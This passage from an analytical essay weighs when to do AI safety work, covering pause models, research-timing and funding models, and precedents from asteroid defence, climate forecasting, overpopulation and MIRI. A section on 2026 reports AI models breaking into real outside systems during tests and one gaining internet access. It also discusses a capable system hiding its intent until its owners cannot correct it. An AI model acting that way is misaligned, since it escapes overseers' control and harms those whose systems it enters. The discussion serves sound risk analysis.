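Waiting helps noticeably only when both are true, and even then it lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points. This is evidence against putting off safety research once AI is close to automating its own development. It is much weaker evidence for starting decades ahead, because far more than half of what people learned in the year 1000 would have been useless for controlling nuclear weapons.

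A limit on monthly risk can rule out a pause that would otherwise be best. Suppose both changes occur and a government caps the hazard at 0.15 a month, roughly a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause can satisfy the rule only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Any earlier, and too much of the knowledge fades before the most dangerous models arrive; any later, and the company has already broken the limit. Gan mainly uses a cap about a third as high, and no starting date satisfies it.

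The results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it achieves nothing, holding back research on better models stretches development from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. To guarantee both the stricter cap and a delay of no more than 12 months, safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Gan finds a policy that meets both limits when it is at least 69 percent as productive. Under this policy, the company does only safety research for a year, then develops its models at the original pace while using all its spare computing power for safety. At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

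Some people who favour a pause want to wait before starting one. They argue that better AI could help with safety research during a later pause, that the public may tolerate only a few months of pause in total, and that today's models may not be dangerous yet. They add that people might turn against safety work if a pause came and no danger appeared. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* lists these reasons and questions all of them. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that stopping will be harder once AI reaches human level. That seems likely if companies and governments come to depend on such systems, though clearer danger could also make them more willing to stop.

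### Have the warnings of 2026 worked?

Hanson wrote in 2022 that no AI system at the time seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. In 2026 there were visible failures of the kind he expected before a disaster, though they did not amount to a coup. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

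OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut off live internet access during its most advanced training runs, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also abandoned the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of alignment failures, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*.

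Hanson's supporters could reasonably say this is how a warning should work. The failures were small enough to survive, and the companies noticed them and changed what they were doing. Other people responded too. *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift*, an October podcast by Liron Shapira and Robert Wright, covers testimony to the US Senate, a federal inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and a safety commitment that AI companies signed at the White House. According to the notes to Shapira's *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he used to think alignment would "just fall out" as AI improved but no longer believes it. Researchers also have real failures to study, which nobody had when Hanson and Dai were arguing.

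There are good reasons to doubt that this is enough. The White House commitment is only "morally binding", in Mowshowitz's words. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, whereas the pauses in Gan's model last a year. Shapira and Wright discussed whether OpenAI's pause was just public relations. China rejected a call from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and that three of its safety employees lost their jobs. Companies have shown that they will stop briefly to fix a specific fault, but not that they would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

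The incidents also came from systems that were easy to catch. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A more capable system might avoid correction by behaving well until its owners could no longer stop it, leaving them no small failures to study. Hanson answers, in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice it becoming superintelligent. Another commenter replied that companies lacked good measures of dangerous abilities and had no automatic way to stop a training run that crossed a threshold. OpenAI can now halt a job within seconds of an order, but somebody still has to recognise the danger and give the order.

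Surviving one warning can also change the case for waiting for another. In the worked example, where the danger was 10 percent likely, waiting made sense only if a timely warning was more than 65 percent likely. If the events of 2026 persuade someone that the danger is 20 percent likely, they should keep waiting only if the next warning is more than 87 percent likely to come in time.

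## Which work should start now, and for which arrival date?

Someone who decides not to wait still has to choose what to do first. They could spend next year testing today's models, training students, raising money or studying for a degree, and each would bring benefits at a different time. In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compared the value of an hour of work in different decades and concluded that the comparison depends heavily on the kind of work.

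### Ord's reasons for working early or late

Ord argues for leaving some work until later because of what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so they often work on the wrong thing. A researcher might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then discover that another risk was larger, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

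Later researchers will also have better tools. Suppose a project needs twelve months of programming today, and in six months new AI tools will make programming three times as fast. Someone who starts now and switches to the new tools when they arrive will finish in eight months. Someone who waits for the tools will finish in ten months but work for only four of them. Waiting saves four months of labour and delays the result by two, which is worth it unless the result is urgent.

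Other kinds of work, such as correcting a bad plan or improving one's own abilities, are worth more when people do them early. In Ord's example of a bad plan, a movement trains specialists in a single risk when it needs people who can move between risks. The sooner somebody notices, the fewer people train for the wrong job. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end, because there is more time to use it. Likewise, the sooner an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

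Growth also takes time. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can yield far more labour, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

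Finally, some work has to happen in order, as people who sided with Dai against Hanson also argued. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others, because the examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Money, political influence and supporters keep much of their value when plans change, so the difficulty of seeing far ahead is a weaker objection to building them up. Ord therefore advised people to concentrate on direction, skills and growth over the next decade and to leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work.

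That advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for building the field ended in 2024, so his own schedule now allows more direct research. Recruiting also has less time to compound. At 20 percent growth a year, an hour of recruiting becomes about a hundred hours after 25 years, nine hours after the 12 years to Ord's current median date of 2038, and two and a half hours after five years.

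Ord allowed for some early research, to find out whether a risk was real or to win academic respect for the field. When the Global Priorities Project posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wanted more early research than that. The reader argued that interesting research attracts people who like doing research, whereas talking about research attracts people who like to talk. A movement might also disband before it does the work it has postponed.

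Another reader pointed out that anyone who works on safety early does a larger share of the total work if AI arrives early. Someone replied that this advantage cancels out, because people who take the easy problems leave harder ones for everyone else. The reply is right if AI arrives late enough for those other people to do their work. If AI arrives in ten years and most safety researchers would have started in twenty, they never work on any of the problems.

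### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this point about early arrival in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Ord added a note to his essay calling the point a major additional reason for early research.

The model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose making AI safe could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are four such ranges, so increasing the total work from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same 25 points but takes ten times as much work. In symbols:

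chance of success = a + b × ln(x)

Here x is the total work people will do before they need the solution, and a and b are constants. One more unit of work adds about b/x to the chance of success, so it helps most where the total will be smallest. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points if the total will be 100 researcher-years, and about 0.011 if it will be 1,000.

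Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years away. The comparison has three parts:

early value ÷ late value = relative likelihood × relative aim × (total late work ÷ total early work)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work on early arrival would be 1.5 times as well aimed because people could see the problem more clearly, and that it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5, and by 10 for the smaller amount of work, gives 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early arrival was about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though late arrival was much more likely.

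This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite. Work on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who makes the total 1 percent larger today leaves it 1 percent larger for as long as the growth lasts. Because the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, that extra 1 percent is worth the same whether AI arrives in ten years or fifty. Scarcity in the future no longer matters, but scarcity in the past does, since it is easier to enlarge a small field by 1 percent than a big one:

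early value ÷ late value = relative likelihood × (past late work ÷ past early work)

By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work relevant to late arrival as to early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people should perhaps do more work on early arrival than they were doing. But the researchers' estimates varied widely. The table below sets one input at a time to their lowest and highest estimates and keeps the other inputs at the median. A result above 1 favours work on early arrival.

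| Input | Range of estimates | Result without growth | Result with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood of early arrival | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| How much better aimed early work is | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | not used |
| Total late work ÷ total early work | 1.4 to 30 | 0.5 to 9.9 | not used |
| Past late work ÷ past early work | 1 to 10 | not used | 0.2 to 2.2 |

Changing one input can reverse the answer in either model. The model without growth gives 0.12 with every input at its lowest estimate and 153 with every input at its highest.

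The assumption of logarithmic returns matters as much as any of these numbers, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the value of an extra unit of work fell with the square root of total work instead, a tenfold difference in the total would change that value by a factor of only about 3.2. The result would then be almost exactly 1, so the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable.

### The same model with today's forecasts

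In 2015 almost everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come late than soon. The next table shows the results of putting current forecasts into the model without growth. Cotton-Barratt did not calculate these updated results, but they use his figures of 1.5 for aim and 10 for total work. They interpolate between the dates that LEAP's experts and Ord have given.

| Forecast | Early period | Late period | Relative likelihood | Result |
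|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers, 2015 | within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | 0.73 | 11 |
| Ord, 2026 | within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | 2.4 | 36 |
| Ord, 2026 | within 5 years | 5 to 70 years | 0.31 | 4.6 |

Under Ord's forecast, AI will probably arrive within 20 years, so 20 years is no longer a useful dividing line. Cotton-Barratt put the line where he thought people's strategies would naturally divide, and invited readers to move it. If it moves to five years, the answer is close to the one from 2015, because Ord's odds of AI arriving within five years are about the same as the Oxford researchers' odds for twenty.

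The tenfold difference in total work also needs checking. On Ord's forecast, a typical early arrival is about three years away and a typical late one about thirteen. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. If all work on AI safety grew at 25 percent a year, the total would increase 9.3 times over the ten years between them, and work on early arrival would be 4.3 times as valuable as work on late arrival. At 10 percent growth, the total would increase only 2.6 times, and work on early arrival would be only 1.2 times as valuable.

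The growth model could now give a very different answer from the one it gave in 2015. Ord believes people who work on AI risk already concentrate heavily on early arrival. If they have done three times as much work for the next five years as for the period after, instead of a third as much, then under the model, work on late arrival becomes nearly ten times as valuable. Nobody has a good count of past work by arrival date, and much of it would help in either case, so that figure is only a reason not to treat 4.6 as settled.

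### How fast should funders spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer 2022) models one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy safety research, buy influence over the people building AI, or keep the money invested. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence loses half its value in about three years. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last efforts achieve little and those in between achieve a lot.

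The table gives the approximate share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If safety is of medium difficulty | If safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The last column changes most because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is decades away, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach it. Funders were spending at most about 3 percent a year in 2022, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend more. The gain depends on the date. The best schedule did 39 percent better than a steady 4 percent a year with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but less than 2 percent better with a 2050 median and hard safety.

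*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by Michael Dickens, uses a simpler model and recommends much slower spending. In the model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on research. If they have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, everyone survives and the donors can use whatever money is left. If not, everyone dies. The donors should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive that decade. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is about 2050, their spending should peak at 3 percent a year. If the median is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year.

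The models differ partly in the value they assign to money after AGI. In Dickens's model, leftover money has value, so donors have a reason to save some. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so leftover money has no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and the donors spent much faster, sometimes using everything they had.

They also make different assumptions about spending a lot at once. Dickens assumes that donors can instantly turn any amount of money into research, so his donors lose nothing by letting their money earn interest first and then funding all the research in one decade. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 percent more research. If so, $10 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $100 million in a single year. Ten years of interest at 5 percent would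 add only about 63 percent to the money, so starting early is much better. Their assumption is more realistic when researchers are scarce, though 23 percent is little more than a guess. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for no more than five minutes.

Several of those inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer cited a median date of 2040 from Metaculus, a forecasting site. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord points to a graph in which the average wait forecast on the site fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that funders' capital was growing at 20 percent a year, and they counted $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a month after they published. In their model, halving the money available for AI safety lowers the chance of success from 32 to 22 percent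 and favors slower spending. But MacAskill and Taylor expect the safety community to be fairly rich if AI arrives soon, because many of its members have invested in leading AI companies.

Shorter forecasts have brought the two models' recommendations closer together. Ord's median date is now 12 years away. That falls between Cook and Corlouer's 2030 and 2040 cases, which were 8 and 18 years away when they wrote, and implies a spending rate of roughly 12 to 30 percent a year if safety is of medium difficulty. Dickens's closest case, a ten-year median, gives a rate of 5 percent. Both models therefore support some spending now for a funder who accepts Ord's forecast, although the recommended rates still differ by a factor of two to six.

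Neither model deals well with research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer think this is probably their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If governments and companies will eventually pay for most safety research, a donor's money matters most before they start.

When asked in the comments, Dickens also applied his model to labour. He replaced investment with recruiting and training, which he assumed would increase the workforce by 20 percent a year. With a median AGI date of 2050 and 1 percent of the necessary workers at the start, the model's best plan was for everyone to recruit until 2050 and only then begin research. Under that plan, no research would have been done if AGI came in 2045. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, and this result is a good reason to doubt that he had.

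### A portfolio, or a bet on early arrival?

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) recommends a portfolio of projects for different arrival dates. He wants governments and academics to do more in case transformative AI comes soon, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it.

Ord expects AI to arrive in a different world if it comes in 2035 instead of 2028. The leading companies, technical methods and US government could be new, and China might make its own advanced chips. Plans that rely on knowing the people who run today's AI companies may then be of little use. Founding a research field, training students and rising through a government department take years to produce results but could be very valuable by 2035. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can,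 which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord had not heard of AI governance when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, from planning to being read. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. If the best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

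The 80 percent figure doesn't account for what else the author could have done. If AI arrives in three years, an unfinished book will have had no effect, while three years of safety research might have been unusually valuable because so few people were doing it. Ord accepts that the shortage of people doing safety research can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied under the essay that most people should concentrate on early arrival. He agreed with Ord that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates but expected AI sooner, giving a 25 percent chance that it would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. He also argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people will have worked on it, and that it is easier to plan for because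 less will have changed by then.

Greenblatt added that work for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work for late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This is persuasive for many projects. Someone who learns to test today's models can later test their successors, but a programme for schoolchildren produces no researchers by 2028. It is less persuasive for work tied to particular companies or politicians, which may be useless in the world Ord describes for 2035. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to an objection about work with a different aim, improving the future if humanity keeps control of AI. The objection is that such work might achieve more if AI comes later. Greenblatt did not accept it but was very unsure.

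Trevor Levin (2026), writing in *Multiplier*, applies Greenblatt's view to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The student would spend 2027 and 2028 on the degree and be 40 percent more effective from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the student can work for seven years before then without the degree, or five years with it. Five years at 140 percent effectiveness equals seven ordinary years, so the two options are equally good.

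Levin then replaces the single date with important decisions spread over time. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt put about 15 percent of their importance before 2029, 45 percent from 2029 to 2036 and 40 percent later. The degree is now slightly better, because the student loses any influence over the first 15 percent but improves their work on the next 45 percent by two-fifths, which is worth 18 percent.

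But one person may achieve more in the early years, when fewer people are working on the problem. Levin supposes that work before 2029 achieves three times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, and that work after 2036 achieves a third as much. The student would then lose 45 and gain 18 by taking the degree, and should start work at once. Levin says these multipliers could be totally wrong, but early work needs to achieve only 1.2 times as much as later work for the degree to be a mistake. Levin's student gains nothing from the degree after 2036, but someone who expects it to help for longer has a stronger reason to take it.

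In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds where AI fully automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and they think the prospects are best in the 2035 case, because a handful of people would be more likely to seize control in the 2027 case and authoritarian countries might have more influence in the 2045 case. They estimate that the future after avoiding a takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. On that estimate, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

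MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly manage that, and should concentrate on early arrival. Funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If AI develops more slowly, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for arrival around 2045 for people trying to improve the future that follows, rather than prevent a takeover.

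MacAskill and Taylor say that if they had estimated how good the future would be on another day, the 2027 case could easily have come out ahead. Their distinction between researchers and funders is more reliable, since it depends mostly on how long it takes to hire and train people. Their comparison also leaves out how likely each date is, so a researcher who thinks 2027 very unlikely may still do better to plan for 2035.

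### Work done close to the danger

Christiano argued in a 2023 comment that late safety work is far more valuable than early work. The comment appeared under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post that opposed speeding up AI even if that might help safety research. He thought most of the safety community's work was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller. Ord had made almost the same estimate nine years earlier.

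Christiano argued that the timing of AI progress matters as well as its speed. If faster progress now takes away a year but slows later progress, people might get half a year back close to the danger. That half-year would make up for the lost year if time then were twice as valuable. He still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful overall. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later conclude that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly.

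A tenfold difference is a reason to prepare for the important period before it begins. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two ways early research could matter once AI does most of the work. If human research adds to what AI produces, a year of it now will make little difference. But if people's skill multiplies what AI produces, because they have to direct it and judge the results, each bit of skill they build today could be worth ten times as much later. Early research would then be a form of Ord's self-improvement, valuable even if nobody used the findings.

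Once AI starts to automate its own development, late work may lose its advantage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18-month scenario as the pause model, but the company can keep developing at full speed. It moves computing power from its customers to safety research, up to a limit on how much service they lose. If it gives safety research a steady 15 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it does most of the safety research near the start, with the same loss of service to customers, the chance falls to 51 percent.

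Early safety findings help more than later ones in this model because they protect the company for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less when safety research is done early, because the company then has less computing power and weaker models to offer them. Computing power for safety research should therefore fall over time relative to computing power for customers, even if the research becomes three times as productive along the way. However, the model assumes that early findings stay useful throughout.

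This rough example combines these arguments. Suppose someone can spend a year either on direct safety research or on training new researchers. If AI arrives late, a year of research now is worth a tenth of a year of research done near the danger, as Ord and Christiano suggest, while a year of training produces either two or ten extra years of research near the danger. If AI arrives early, the training comes too late to help, and the year of research is worth either one year or ten, with the higher value reflecting how few people had time to work on the problem. The table shows how likely early arrival must be for direct research to be the better choice.

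| What the training produces | Research worth 1 if AI arrives early | Research worth 10 if AI arrives early |
|---|---|---|
| 2 extra years of research | 66% | 16% |
| 10 extra years of research | 91% | 50% |

If early arrival means within five years, its chance is 1 in 5 on Ord's forecast, and training is better in every case except the top right. On Greenblatt's forecast of automated AI research, the chance is about 1 in 2, which makes the bottom right case very nearly a tie. So even on Greenblatt's forecast, a gifted teacher whose students would go on to do years of good research may do just as well to keep teaching. Even on Ord's forecast, an experienced researcher who would train only a few people should probably do the research now.

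## Has preparing decades ahead worked before?

Ord's advice to train people and build institutions years in advance works only if they are still useful when the danger arrives. Nobody can yet check this for an AI catastrophe. But people have been preparing for asteroid impacts, climate change and overpopulation for decades, and a few have worked on AI safety since about 2000.

### Asteroids

In the early 1990s, astronomers were discovering only a few large near-Earth asteroids a month. At that rate, finding nearly all of them would have taken several centuries. Congress asked NASA for a faster method. In 1992, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed a network of telescopes that could do the job in about 25 years. A large impact was extremely unlikely in any given year, but once astronomers knew an asteroid's orbit, they could calculate its path for the next few centuries. If one was going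 to hit the Earth, NASA expected that people would usually have at least several decades to respond.

Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre wide by 2008. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the agency was close to that goal by 2009, and it has since exceeded 90 percent. NASA badly missed a second target, set in 2005, of finding 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide (roughly the size that can destroy a city) by 2020. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts the share found at 43 percent and estimates that finishing would take another 30 years at the current rate. A new space telescope should speed up the search, but it will launch no earlier than September 2027.

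The asteroid searches were cheap: in 2010 SpaceNews reported that NASA spent $4 million a year on them. Suppose an asteroid more than 1 kilometre wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average and kills a quarter of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, that is 4,000 expected deaths a year. If the searches made it possible to prevent only 1 percent of those deaths, they would cost $100,000 per death prevented, a hundredth of the $10 million a government might pay. So far they have found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth, which is also useful because it means nobody has to pay to deflect one.

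Finding an asteroid early makes it easier to deflect. As a rough guide:

distance moved = change in speed × time until impact

Changing an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre a second shifts its position by about 6,300 kilometres over twenty years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With one year's warning, the push would have to be twenty times as strong to shift it as far. In September 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small, harmless asteroid that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened its twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million, as much as eighty years of searching at the 2010 rate of spending. It came thirty years after the report that proposed the search.

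A real asteroid alert came in 2025. A telescope in Chile had first observed 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network's timeline, *2024 YR4* (2026), shows that by late January the chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had risen above 1 percent, the network's threshold for sending out a notification. The chance peaked at 3.1 percent, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*, and by the end of February astronomers had all but ruled out an impact.

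The odds rose before they fell because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a strip 100 Earth widths long. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. Better measurements might shorten the strip to 32 Earth widths with the Earth still inside it, which raises the chance to 3.1 percent. If the next measurements put the Earth outside the strip, the chance drops to zero. About 31 in 32 alerts at that level should end this way, so the alert was not a mistake. A 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when new observations ruled that out too. NASA (2026) explains that the asteroid's orbit had not shifted and that astronomers knew it more precisely.

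An AI catastrophe is harder to predict than an asteroid impact. Astronomers with the same observations calculate nearly the same orbit, but forecasters who look at the same evidence about AI disagree by decades about dates and by a factor of ten or more about the risk. Their forecasts can also change the outcome by changing what companies and governments do. The asteroid surveys are good evidence that watching for a distant danger can be cheap and effective when people know what to measure, but much weaker evidence that watching AI will work.

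### Climate change

Climate scientists made a good long-range forecast too, but governments did little about it for decades. In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. That range stayed largely unchanged for 40 years (Sousounis 2020). In 2021 the UN's climate panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate still at 3°C.

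Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so we can compare Charney's range with what has happened since:

eventual warming = warming per doubling × log₂(carbon dioxide now ÷ carbon dioxide before industry)

Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million to about 425, which is 60 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Charney's range therefore implies between 0.9 and 2.7°C of warming, with a central estimate of 1.8°C. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C so far. This check is rough because the oceans warm slowly, other greenhouse gases add to the warming and some air pollution hides part of it. The range is also hard to miss, since its top is three times its bottom. Still, Charney's group got the direction and approximate size of the change right with very crude computer models, and Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change* reasonably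 calls the group's report an exemplar of good science.

The group was less accurate about timing. It thought the oceans might delay the full warming by several decades, but later research suggests centuries. AI forecasters could also predict the right outcome but get its timing wrong, though in their case it could come sooner than they expected.

Since 1979, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled. Waiting makes the problem harder because the gas builds up. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes before it passes some limit, and emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If countries start cutting at once and cut by the same amount every year, they have 50 years to reach zero. If they wait ten years, they have 30. If they wait twenty, they have 10, and each yearly cut must be five times as large as if they had started at once.

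In 2014 the US Council of Economic Advisers reviewed earlier studies and estimated that each decade of delay raises the cost of meeting a given climate target by about 40 percent on average. Solar panels are far cheaper now than in 1979, but partly because a few governments bought them early, so they are a poor example of the benefits of waiting.

### Overpopulation

The best historical argument against acting on confident forecasts of disaster comes from the predictions of the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A revised edition in 1971 extended the period to the 1980s. According to the Pulitzer Center, Ehrlich later predicted that 65 million of them would be Americans, about a third of the US population at the time.

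Famines killed millions of people in those two decades, but far fewer than hundreds of millions, and the US had none. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person has more to eat. Ehrlich was predicting only ten or twenty years ahead, so distance alone does not explain his mistake. He correctly expected the population to grow quickly but underestimated how much food farmers could produce.

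Other people had prepared for the problem decades ahead. Plant breeders had been developing better wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers there planted the new varieties. This work would have been worth doing even if no famine had been coming, because poor people benefit from cheap grain in any year.

Ehrlich wanted much harsher measures. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) reports that he wanted food aid to India to depend on the forced sterilisation of people with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". In the mid-1970s, after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended democracy, the Indian state ran a coercive campaign that sterilised millions of men. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that the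 government gave local officials quotas.

Ehrlich is not solely to blame for this. At least six books had revived fears of overpopulation in the two decades after the Second World War, according to Deseret News (2026), and India's government had already begun to embrace population control. But the economist Gita Sen told Retro Report that the book's message appealed to India's elites, who preferred to blame poverty on large families rather than on an unequal economy.

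Sterilisation would have been a poor response even if the famine forecast had been right. If births add 3.5 percent to a population each year and a campaign prevents a quarter of them, there are about 4 percent fewer people to feed after five years. India's wheat harvest grew by more than 60 percent in five years. In the test for an actionable forecast, sterilisation had a very small r on Ehrlich's own timetable, and it did severe and often permanent harm whether or not the famine came. Someone who gave the famine a 10 percent chance would have had good reason to fund crop research, but not to sterilise anyone by force.

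### Early AI safety research

The oldest organisation working on AI safety is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to its own history (MIRI 2024), its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to safety in about 2003. From 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it began to focus on a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations.

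One problem the programme studied was how an AI could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that standard decision theory assumes an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could work out in advance exactly what its successor would do, but a real agent can't predict something smarter than itself. Researchers had results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

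MIRI originally meant to build a safe, world-changing AI itself. Dai, who argued with Yudkowsky about this plan, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI gave it up mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment was. In 2017 MIRI started looking for a new way to build AI without the usual machine learning methods. Three years later its director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, nearly twice NASA's yearly spending on asteroid surveys a decade earlier. It now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and at the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

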